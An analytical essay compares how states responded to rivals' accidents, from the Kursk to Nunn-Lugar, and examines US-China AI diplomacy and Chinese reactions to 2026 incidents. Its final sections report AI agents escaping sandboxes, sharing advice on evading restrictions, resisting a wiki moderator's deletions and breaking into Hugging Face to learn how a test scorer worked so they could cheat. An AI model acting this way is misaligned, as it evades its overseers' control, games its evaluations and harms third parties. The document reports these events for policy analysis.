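Russia's responses to two submarine accidents five years apart show how much a state's willingness to accept help can change. The *Kursk*, a nuclear-powered submarine with 118 men aboard, sank in the Barents Sea on 12 August 2000 after two explosions. Norwegian instruments recorded the blasts, and American submarines were in the area to monitor a Russian exercise. Russia announced the accident two days later, and Britain, Norway and the United States then offered help.

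Moscow at first said it could manage alone. It accepted the British and Norwegian offers on 16 August, but not the American one. Norwegian divers opened the rear hatch on 21 August and found the compartment flooded. Einar Skorgen, the Norwegian admiral who worked with the Russians, complained that they had given him wrong information about the wreck. Some Russian admirals blamed the sinking on a collision with a NATO submarine. Russian investigators later traced the explosions to fuel leaking from a torpedo.

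The delay probably didn't cause any deaths. A note found on one officer's body showed that 23 men had survived the explosions, but Russian investigators concluded that the men died within about eight hours. No foreign team could have arrived that quickly, even with an immediate invitation. But the delay badly damaged President Vladimir Putin's reputation, because Russians watched on television as the sailors' families pleaded for a rescue.

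In August 2005 the AS-28, a Russian mini-submarine with a crew of seven, became tangled in nets and cables about 190 metres down off the Kamchatka peninsula. This time Russia asked for foreign help within about a day, and Britain, the United States and Japan responded. A British team arrived first and cut the submarine free with a remote-controlled vehicle called Scorpio. All seven men survived after three days trapped underwater. The cables belonged to a Russian underwater listening system, so Russia had let sailors from a NATO country work beside secret military equipment.

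Memories of the *Kursk* probably had a lot to do with this. The two navies were also better prepared. NATO had set up an office to coordinate submarine rescues after the *Kursk* sank, and Russian sailors had taken part in a NATO rescue exercise only weeks before the AS-28 got stuck. Russian officers knew what equipment existed and whom to call. The AS-28 accident was also easier to deal with because the vessel carried no nuclear reactor or missiles, and its crew had air for days rather than hours.

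Neither rescue required the helpers to give up much. A submarine crew's survival doesn't shift the balance of power, and any gain from exploiting the accident would have been small compared with the disgrace of being caught. The two cases are therefore better evidence of whether a state will accept help than of whether its rival will offer it when a valuable secret is at stake.

### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

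When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia and three other new countries held tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Their governments were short of money, and guards at some sites went unpaid. American officials feared that somebody would steal or sell a weapon. The US Congress voted that year to let the Pentagon spend $400 million of its budget to help secure and destroy the weapons. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored the programme.

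It was the most generous help in any of the six cases, and the United States had more to fear and more to gain than in any of the others. The programme deactivated more than 7,500 strategic warheads, many of which had been aimed at American cities, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their nuclear weapons to Russia by the end of 1996. In the terms of the earlier model, the spillover was high, and making the other side safer did not reduce the United States' relative power. Critics worried that the money would let Russia spend more of its own on new weapons, but the United States mostly provided equipment and services rather than cash.

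Even so, the programme nearly failed in Congress. Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had first proposed $1 billion, including humanitarian aid, but withdrew the idea when colleagues objected to sending money abroad during a recession. Nunn and Lugar then asked for less and made a narrower argument about American security, and the Senate approved their proposal by 86 votes to 8. The first sum they won was less than 0.2 percent of the defence budget. A leader who wanted to help a rival after an AI accident might also need to argue that doing so would serve their own country's security.

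The effect of the danger of nuclear theft is hard to separate from the effect of Russia's weakness. By 1992 the United States no longer saw Russia as an equal competitor and wanted its new government to succeed. The cooperation declined as the rivalry returned. Russia ended most of the joint work on its territory at the end of 2014, after it annexed Crimea and the West imposed sanctions, although nuclear theft still endangered both countries. Neither China nor the United States is now in the position Russia was in in 1992.

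### Earthquakes and existing thaws

People who hope a shared disaster can reconcile rivals often point to Greece and Turkey. On 17 August 1999, an earthquake near the Turkish city of İzmit killed more than 17,000 people. Greek rescuers arrived quickly, and ordinary Greeks donated blood and money. Three weeks later, a smaller earthquake killed 143 people in Athens, and Turkish rescuers came to dig through the rubble. In December, Greece dropped its objection to Turkey's candidacy for European Union membership.

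But the two governments had begun to make peace before the earthquakes. They had almost fought over an uninhabited islet in 1996, and relations worsened again in February 1999, when Turkish agents captured the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan, whom Greek diplomats had been sheltering in Kenya. The Greek foreign minister lost his job over the affair. His successor, George Papandreou, got on well with his Turkish counterpart, İsmail Cem. They cooperated during that spring's war in Kosovo, exchanged letters, and by July had officials discussing trade, tourism and crime. Greek leaders had also started to think that Turkey would be easier to live with if it hoped to join the EU.

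The earthquakes gave these politicians public support, and they probably moved faster because of it. Without the earlier talks, the sympathy might have faded within weeks. The sympathy didn't settle the hardest questions, and Greece and Turkey still disagree about Cyprus and their rights in the Aegean Sea.

Ilan Kelman (2012) reached a similar conclusion about many other countries in *Disaster Diplomacy*. He found that disasters can speed up diplomacy already under way, but he found no good example of one that created lasting peace by itself. For example, after an earthquake killed more than 26,000 people in the Iranian city of Bam in December 2003, American military aircraft flew doctors and supplies into Iran. The United States then proposed sending a delegation led by Senator Elizabeth Dole, but Iran turned it down, and relations soon went back to how they had been.

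Kelman's rule is difficult to test, because neighbouring governments nearly always have some earlier contact that a historian can call a thaw. The rule is also about reconciliation, and containing an AI accident requires less than that. American planes landed at Bam without any reconciliation. Two governments that dislike each other could likewise exchange the addresses of infected servers for a week and then resume their disputes.

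### Larger samples

Statistical studies look beyond famous cases by comparing many countries over many years. There are good reasons to expect that a disaster could make conflict either more or less likely. It may tempt a rival to attack the weakened state, or lead the weakened state's government to start a conflict to distract its own people. But it may also leave both sides with less money for fighting and a sympathetic public.

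Travis Nelson's *When Disaster Strikes* (2010) examines disasters and conflict between states. *Avalanches and Olive Branches* (2011), by Seden Akcinaroglu, Jonathan DiCicco and Elizabeth Radziszewski, combines statistics with case studies of rival states and reports evidence that natural disasters can help rivals towards peace. The same disaster could make a skirmish more likely in the first month and a settlement more likely in the following years.

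Findings on disasters and civil war depend heavily on which disasters the researcher counts. Dawn Brancati (2007) studied earthquakes in 185 countries between 1975 and 2002 and found that they made conflict within a country more likely, especially when they were strong and struck crowded, poor areas. Rune Slettebak (2012) found that the risk of civil war was lower after storms, floods and other climate-related disasters. AI accidents belong to neither category, so applying either result to them would be rash.

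A large statistical effect can also be a poor guide to any one crisis. If two rivals had a 2 percent chance of a military clash in an ordinary year and a 3 percent chance after a disaster, the disaster would raise the risk by half. That increase would matter a great deal to a government planning for many crises, but there would still be no clash 97 times out of 100. These numbers are invented, though military clashes are in fact rare, even between rivals. Data on military disputes also leave out theft and propaganda, which are more common forms of exploitation.

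### Why the cases may mislead

Earthquakes and floods seldom spread from one rival to the other, so a state seldom protects itself by helping, and nobody suspects the victim of causing the disaster on purpose. If AI agents escaped into a rival's networks, the responding state could protect itself by helping, and it might suspect the rival of releasing them deliberately. The statistical studies are therefore better evidence about sympathy and the temptation to exploit a rival than about what governments do when they are in danger themselves.

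The six Soviet and Russian cases aren't a fair sample either. Historians know about them because they were dramatic and because American archives, Russian politicians or journalists eventually released the details. Nobody has a list of the small accidents that a rival noticed and ignored. China was not the origin state or the responding state in any of the six cases, and its archives are much harder to use.

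Secrecy probably also makes exploitation look rarer than it is. Rescues usually happen in public, while a theft works best if the victim never finds out. Reporters exposed the K-129 salvage within months, but according to the CIA's *The Glomar Explorer*, no detailed official account was public until 2010, 36 years after the lift. The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub* credits private researchers with getting that account released. Governments sometimes hide help too, but they have less reason to keep it secret for decades. If a state secretly copied a rival's AI model during an emergency, the public might not find out until long after the model was obsolete.

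## What have Washington and Beijing said they would do?

Washington and Beijing both say that people must keep control of AI, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither has publicly promised to help the other contain an AI accident or to refrain from exploiting one. Secret memos show what American officials wanted from Chernobyl, but the evidence on AI consists mostly of speeches, summit statements and the recollections of people who attended the talks.

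### Geneva and Lima

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023, which warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm by accident as well as on purpose. Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and authorised talks between their officials, who met in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported a week later that both governments had publicly called the meeting "constructive". The official statements did not reveal the disagreement. The Chinese delegates might remember the meeting differently, since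 the former officials the newspaper names are American.

The two sides had come to the talks for different reasons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw them as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The White House and the State Department, which led the American side, wanted a specialised discussion of risk. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". China was behind in AI, so its officials could have seen a limit on everyone as a way to keep China behind.

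In August 2024, China announced a second round of talks, but more than two years passed without one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this gap "remarkable" given how fast AI was advancing.

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement, in Lima in November 2024, that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command, because a president could make the decision himself while relying on an AI system's reading of the radar. The agreement addresses one way an AI accident could become a nuclear war, but not what either country would do if the other's AI agents were out of control in its hospitals. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, and that they didn't seem very interested.

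### What China's own documents say about loss of control

Chinese experts were writing about runaway AI at home, though Chinese officials may have called it academic in Geneva. Four months later, the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is guidance rather than law. It discussed future systems that might acquire resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. A second version, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

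In February 2025, China's leaders issued a revised national emergency plan that covers AI alongside older dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. That April, Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for monitoring AI, giving early warning of its risks and responding to emergencies.

It is hard to know how much these documents concern escaped agents, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official preparing for an AI *anquan* emergency might be thinking of a model that copies itself or of fake videos that start a riot. The documents mainly cover what Chinese agencies and companies should do at home, and they contain no promise to help a foreign government. They could still affect how China responds to an American accident, because officials who have planned for their own accident are more likely to understand a warning about another country's.

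American officials disagree about how seriously Chinese leaders take the danger. Sullivan thinks they still find it rather abstract, because they care more about putting AI to use in industry than about building a system that matches people at everything. Daniel Remler, who attended the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts that Chinese leaders are as uninterested or uninformed as they claim.

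The Trump administration's AI plan, published in July 2025, recommended that federal agencies prepare to respond to AI incidents. It also called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern AI.

### The talks resume

The Trump administration changed its mind about talking to China in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that could break into well-defended computer systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals about the model had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Trump visited Beijing in May, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

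At that point, both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Misuse is easier to discuss than loss of control. If a gang uses AI to rob banks in both countries, neither government has to admit that its own laboratory failed, and neither gains much from the other's losses.

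Sullivan had described Chinese officials as seeing a trap in American proposals, and Chinese suspicion continued. When news of the planned talks came out in July, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted them because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

The first round of AI talks took place in September. China's Commerce Ministry announced that it was part of the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks.

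Bessent and He, the trade negotiators responsible for AI, can reach their presidents quickly, which matters in an emergency. But they also bargain over tariffs and chips, so a trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and either side could be tempted to demand concessions for cooperating on safety.

### The September agreement, line by line

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The White House published its account of the results on 25 September, and the Chinese government followed with its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, which are only three sentences long.

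| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

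The American and Chinese passages match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. They differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

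Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than any person. The difference is harmless as long as everyone knows what Trump means. But an official who read the White House wording in the researchers' sense could argue that an ordinary AI agent breaking into a power company doesn't count as an incident.

The two governments gave no date for opening the channel and did not define an incident. They also accepted no duty to report anything, unlike the states that joined the nuclear notification convention after Chernobyl. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Two months later, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying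 each other. That is a weaker commitment than agreeing to establish a channel, but it may be a more accurate description.

### From New York to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest American explanation of the channel on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to prepared remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned that their interests "will not always coincide".

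Two days later, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation while restricting technology exports.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, Xi called for more communication and coordination to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but conceded that the technology had "some bad elements".

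Trump sounded more willing to regulate a day later. He announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and told a Fox News reporter that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He could accept a few rules agreed with one other country and still reject a world regulator, but he hasn't said what those rules would be.

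The most specific claim came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. China's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. If the leaders did agree, they extended the idea behind the Lima agreement from nuclear weapons to other major operations. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

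The second round of the AI dialogue was to take place on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Some commentators want the dialogue to go beyond emergencies. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that it next cover what developers must do before they release a system.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade talks may leave little time for AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the leaders still have to complete a set of tariff cuts and decide what happens to a tariff truce that runs out on 10 January.

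### Policies that point the other way

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent defended the restrictions after the summit and said the United States "must stay ahead" in AI.

Washington also accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers to get much of its ability cheaply. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of doing this in "industrial-scale campaigns", though it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. The United States issued an advisory on the subject in September. If an American model escaped, officials who believe that Chinese companies are already copying American models would be suspicious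 of any Chinese request for technical details about it.

Bessent went further on CNBC, calling Chinese models "dangerous" and claiming that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from them, although the best-known break-ins of 2026 involved American AI agents. He leads the American side of the AI dialogue. If Beijing reported that one of its laboratories had lost control of its agents, he would have to decide whether to believe it was an accident, having already told the public that Chinese models were behind such attacks.

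Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this will care a great deal about relative gains and little about his reputation when the next accident happens. But Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more room to approve talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less cooperative just when an accident in either country would matter more.

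Both governments have rejected calls to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September for pacing AI development, with the two countries cooperating. According to ChinaTechNews, Chinese leaders and state-backed media criticised his warnings as "fearmongering" meant to give America an advantage. Trump had called fears that AI might end humanity a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China the advantage. Before the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

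Either government would find it hard to win its rival's help with an AI accident by promising to slow down afterwards, and even harder after refusing to slow down in calmer times.

### What the incident channel would need

A phone line helps only if the person who picks it up has something to report and knows what to do next. Suppose AI agents escape from a laboratory in California on a Monday and reach a Chinese hospital network on Tuesday. Washington could warn Beijing in time only if four arrangements were already in place.

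**Domestic reporting.** The laboratory would have to tell its own government. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed, although the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The laboratory might have 15 days to report the escape, or no duty to report it at all. The state office plays no part in diplomacy, and there is no equivalent federal law.

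China requires much faster reporting of cyber incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious ones within an hour, and most other network operators within four. But the rules seem to be aimed at organisations whose own networks are hit, and might not cover a Chinese laboratory whose AI agents have broken into someone else's network.

Officials would then have to decide whether the escape was serious enough to report. Bessent has said only that the channel is for "serious incidents". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether that would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. If the threshold is too low, staff will start to ignore alerts, but if officials wait for proof of great damage, the warning will come too late. The two governments could agree to call each other whenever a developer can't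 confirm within a few hours that it has stopped its agents, or when the agents have entered the other country's networks.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the alert channel. Each side would need duty officers at all hours, with the authority to wake a minister and access to engineers who can read the logs. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so an alert sent from Washington at noon would arrive in Beijing at 1 a.m.

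Neither Washington nor Beijing has announced rules for what happens after one warns the other of an AI accident. An officer in Beijing who received an American warning would need to know how quickly to reply, what questions to ask and who else may see the answers. American officials would want to know whether China might publish the warning or pass the technical details to its intelligence services. The two sides would also need a way to ask for help.

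Domestic incident reporting is the only measure publicly known to exist, and it is only partly in place. Washington and Beijing may have agreed on more in private, and they would have good reasons to keep phone numbers and technical details secret. They have less reason to hide the definition of an incident, because companies can't report one without knowing what counts.

The channel Bessent has described also doesn't clearly cover the case in which China notices escaped American agents before the laboratory does. According to EconoTimes, he wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models", which covers a government reporting its own accident. Nothing published so far would require Beijing to pass on a warning.

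### Have they promised to help, or not to exploit?

A promise to notify a rival of an accident does not commit either government to help contain it or to refrain from exploiting it. A government could report its own accident on time and then refuse all assistance, and the rival could use the report to time a theft from the laboratory. A government might hesitate to use the channel at all without some limit on what the recipient may do.

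In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama came closer to both promises in a cybersecurity agreement. They pledged that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Both sides also agreed to answer requests for help with malicious cyber activity, to cooperate in reducing such activity from their own territory, and to set up a hotline for disputes over these requests.

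On paper, this is close to what an AI accident would require. If American AI agents were running on a rented server in China, Washington could ask Beijing to shut it down. But the agreement was about cybercrime, and a government could dispute whether an accident with no criminal behind it counts as malicious activity. The pledge against theft also leaves out spying for military purposes, so a state that copied an escaped model's weights could say it wanted them for national defence.

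The agreement's later history is discouraging. Senior officials from both countries met several times to carry it out, and the first Trump administration held one meeting of a successor dialogue in 2017 before the talks lapsed. The security company FireEye found in 2016 that Chinese intrusions into companies had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun before the pledge. In 2018 an official at the US National Security Agency accused China of going well beyond what the pledge allowed. China denied stealing trade secrets.

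In 2026 Washington and Beijing have talked about dialogue, coordination and alerts, and Xi told Trump in September that they could work together to guard against malicious use of AI. None of these statements commits either government to do anything if the other has an accident. CBS News reported that Trump saw limits to what the United States would share with China, and most forms of help would involve sharing.

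### Do such statements predict behaviour?

Optimists can point out that both governments have become more open to cooperating on AI safety. In May 2024, Chinese delegates reportedly didn't want to discuss runaway AI, and in 2025 Washington wasn't interested in the dialogue. By November 2026, Xi was calling for coordination to keep AI under human control, and Bessent was describing an alert system. This happened while the two countries were fighting over chips, so a bad relationship doesn't rule out cooperation on safety.

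Modest arrangements also have a fairly good record. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks on shared risks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some use in them. Their model is a 1998 agreement under which the two countries' armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. Such meetings let officials learn each other's names before anything goes wrong. AI officials have had few such chances because the two governments held no dialogue on AI before Geneva.

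Sceptics reply that a statement reveals little about a government's intentions if the government would have said the same thing whatever it intended, and that nobody loses votes or money by favouring human control of AI. Even a government that sincerely wants a rival's accident contained may gain more by exploiting it.

The sceptics have evidence from past crises too. China cancelled the maritime safety meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they didn't resume until 2024. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that an existing hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. These cases suggest that Beijing tends to stop talking during a crisis to show displeasure.

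The sceptics are probably right about exploitation, because neither government has said anything in 2026 that would raise the penalty for stealing a model, and the 2015 pledge against theft didn't last. The optimists have a better case on warnings. A warning takes little effort, and both leaders have now approved the idea, so an official who passes one on is less likely to be accused of helping the enemy.

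Commitments that are politically harder to make would be better evidence of what each government would do. The United States could pass a federal law requiring laboratories to report an escape within hours, which would anger some companies. China could let its engineers answer American questions without first seeking political approval. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the test of the summits is whether officials turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. For the incident channel, they could start with test calls at night to check whether anyone answers.

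## How did China react when American AI agents escaped control in 2026?

Chinese officials and state media responded to the American AI accidents of 2026 by criticising the companies responsible, praising Chinese models and giving security advice to people in China. The Chinese government is not known to have offered help. It had little chance to do so, because both main accidents were over before the public knew who had caused them.

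### What the agents did

Both accidents involved agents that OpenAI had not meant to give free access to the internet. In May and June they took over DseWiki, a small German site where programmers write and edit pages together. The technology site tbreak reports that they made their first successful edit on 24 May and became much more active in June. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they posted 18,000 messages in six weeks, under 3,700 names they had given themselves. They exchanged test answers and advice on getting around their restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, they also fought the site's moderator to keep their posts up. OpenAI has acknowledged this as a misalignment incident, in which agents depart from their instructions or safety limits. Reuters broke the story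 on 4 September.

The July attack on Hugging Face was more serious. OpenAI had given its agents a set of hacking tests, some of which may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and some 700 joined the attack (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

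Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days at OpenAI for their investigation. Their agreement with the company covered the agents' behaviour but not the extent of the break-in, so the account of the damage comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

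Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked its agents to the break-in the next day. It told the public on 21 July, after it had begun shutting down the tests. A foreign government that relied on public information could have helped with the investigation, but it would have been too late to help contain the agents. It would have had even less opportunity to help in the German wiki case, because Reuters' report came about two months after the agents' busiest period.

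### Chinese reactions from July to September

After OpenAI's admission, state-led accounts on the Chinese social network Weibo promoted the hashtags "OpenAI lost control of its model" and "Hugging Face sought help from a Chinese model". ChinaTalk, an American newsletter that translates and analyses Chinese writing on technology, cautions that Beijing may not have ordered this, because Chinese media know that nationalism sells. Whether or not it was ordered, the campaign used an American accident as publicity for China, which is a mild form of exploitation. It couldn't hinder containment, because the agents had already stopped.

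Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, was more interested in the technical problem. In two commentaries in July, he wrote that a human hacker may give up after several hundred failures, but an agent can fail ten thousand times and still get in. He called for firm limits on what agents can access and for stricter disclosure of AI accidents that separates confirmed facts from speculation. His company sells security products, so he had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. His advice was mainly about self-protection, but American companies could use it too.

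*Beijing Review*, a state-run magazine for foreign readers, went furthest in claiming credit. In *Who's watching the machines?* (3 August 2026), it said that Chinese AI security technology had "ultimately neutralized" the incident. It took this as proof that no country can build an effective defence alone, and complained that geopolitical rivalry keeps countries from sharing security information. It also grouped the accident with an unrelated event, a reported American use of AI in a military strike on Venezuela. The magazine was exploiting the accident and calling for cooperation at the same time. Its practical argument was still sound, because agents can cross borders in an instant while the laws and emergency procedures for stopping them remain national.

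On 9 August the state news agency Xinhua published *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026), which also covered similar disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. The analysis was fairly balanced. It noted that the known break-outs had caused no massive data theft or lasting damage, and it quoted an Oxford researcher who blamed the deliberate removal of safety guardrails rather than an AI going rogue. But it also raised the suspicion that the companies were advertising. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking ability "conveniently serves as an ad for it".

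Xinhua's readers could take this as criticism of American companies or as reassurance. The reassurance might do more harm in a future accident, because an official who believes American laboratories exaggerate for publicity may be slow to act on a real warning from one.

*Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper published by China's science ministry, covered the Hugging Face attack on 29 August. It drew on the reports that OpenAI and the outside investigators had published three days earlier, with Chinese translations. ChinaTalk describes the coverage as strongly worded but neutral and technical, with no policy proposals. In a separate article, the newspaper interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute under China's industry ministry, who argued that defenders must use AI to fight AI and treat every agent as a potential insider threat. The newspaper was helping Chinese organisations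 prepare without seeking political advantage from the attack, which is closest to staying aloof.

Through the translations, an American company and American researchers made it easier for people in a rival country to learn from an American accident, without waiting for the two governments to set up a channel.

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, published an article on the messaging app WeChat on 17 September. According to Global Times, the article described how, when administrators began deleting pages on the German wiki, the agents there warned each other, made backups and found new places to meet. The ministry argued that one agent that crosses a line may still be controllable, but that a group of agents teaching each other to evade detection breaches AI's safety boundaries. It advised readers to limit what agents may do, stop any that act without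 permission and keep the records.

The ministry also complained that the companies had noticed the problem within weeks and failed to issue a specific public warning. OpenAI has admitted a related failure in the Hugging Face case. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission, but the leaders of its security response in early July did not understand how extensively the agents were communicating. The ministry's complaint resembles Western criticism of Soviet secrecy after Chernobyl, which also made a fair point while embarrassing a rival.

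The article therefore combined self-protection with mild exploitation. The ministry could have given real help by revealing whether OpenAI's agents had tried to enter Chinese websites. This question was already topical because Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites* (2026) had appeared eight days earlier. Global Times' account of the article mentions no Chinese sites and no plan to share records with OpenAI.

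Chinese officials also updated their guidance that month. The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own development in a way that could exceed human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). The same column quotes a more worrying response from Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could feel the risks that American companies were debating, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Xu doesn't speak for the government, but if other Chinese executives agree with him, American accidents could encourage Chinese laboratories to go faster.

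### What GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face

*Beijing Review*'s claim that Chinese technology neutralised the incident is based on Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own detection system, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine alerts. Its staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models' guardrails blocked this work because the log was full of real attack commands, so the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. With the model's help, staff took hours rather than days to reconstruct the timeline and identify which login credentials the agents had touched.

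Accounts differ on whether Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 counts as defence. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, told CNBC that it had used the model to analyse the attack and had contained it very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read the reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators closely and saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk agrees with Patel and concludes that Hugging Face mostly used the model to investigate afterwards.

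The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a company can't be sure an intruder is gone until it knows which credentials to cancel. GLM-5.2 probably helped Hugging Face clean up, but it didn't stop the agents. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's networks and continued there until OpenAI's monitoring caught them on 19 July. American engineers ended the accident by shutting down the tests.

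The Chinese government had no part in this. According to Forkast, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model without asking. The US government had put Z.ai on an export blacklist in January 2025, but an American company could run its model without contacting anyone in China. The attack data and the stolen credentials never left Hugging Face's systems.

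Beijing's earlier policies may have contributed indirectly, since it has long favoured open models for its own economic and diplomatic reasons. ChinaTalk expects no major reversal of that preference unless something sudden happens. But on 16 October the government proposed export controls on advanced AI, including agents that can plan and coordinate on their own, according to Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots*. If the final rules restrict the release of model weights, a future victim abroad might not be able to download a Chinese model.

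### How people used the story to promote Chinese models

Chinese media emphasized GLM-5.2's role much more than Hugging Face had. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day" and quoted Zhang Yue, a professor at Shandong University, on the value of open models for checking and supervising complex AI systems. Anquan Neican, a Chinese cybersecurity think tank, concluded that Chinese models are better than American ones at cyber defence.

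Hugging Face found GLM-5.2 more useful because no provider's guardrails restricted it, not because it had outperformed American models in a test of skill. The lack of guardrails is also useful to attackers. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face thought the agents might be running on an unrestricted open-weight model.

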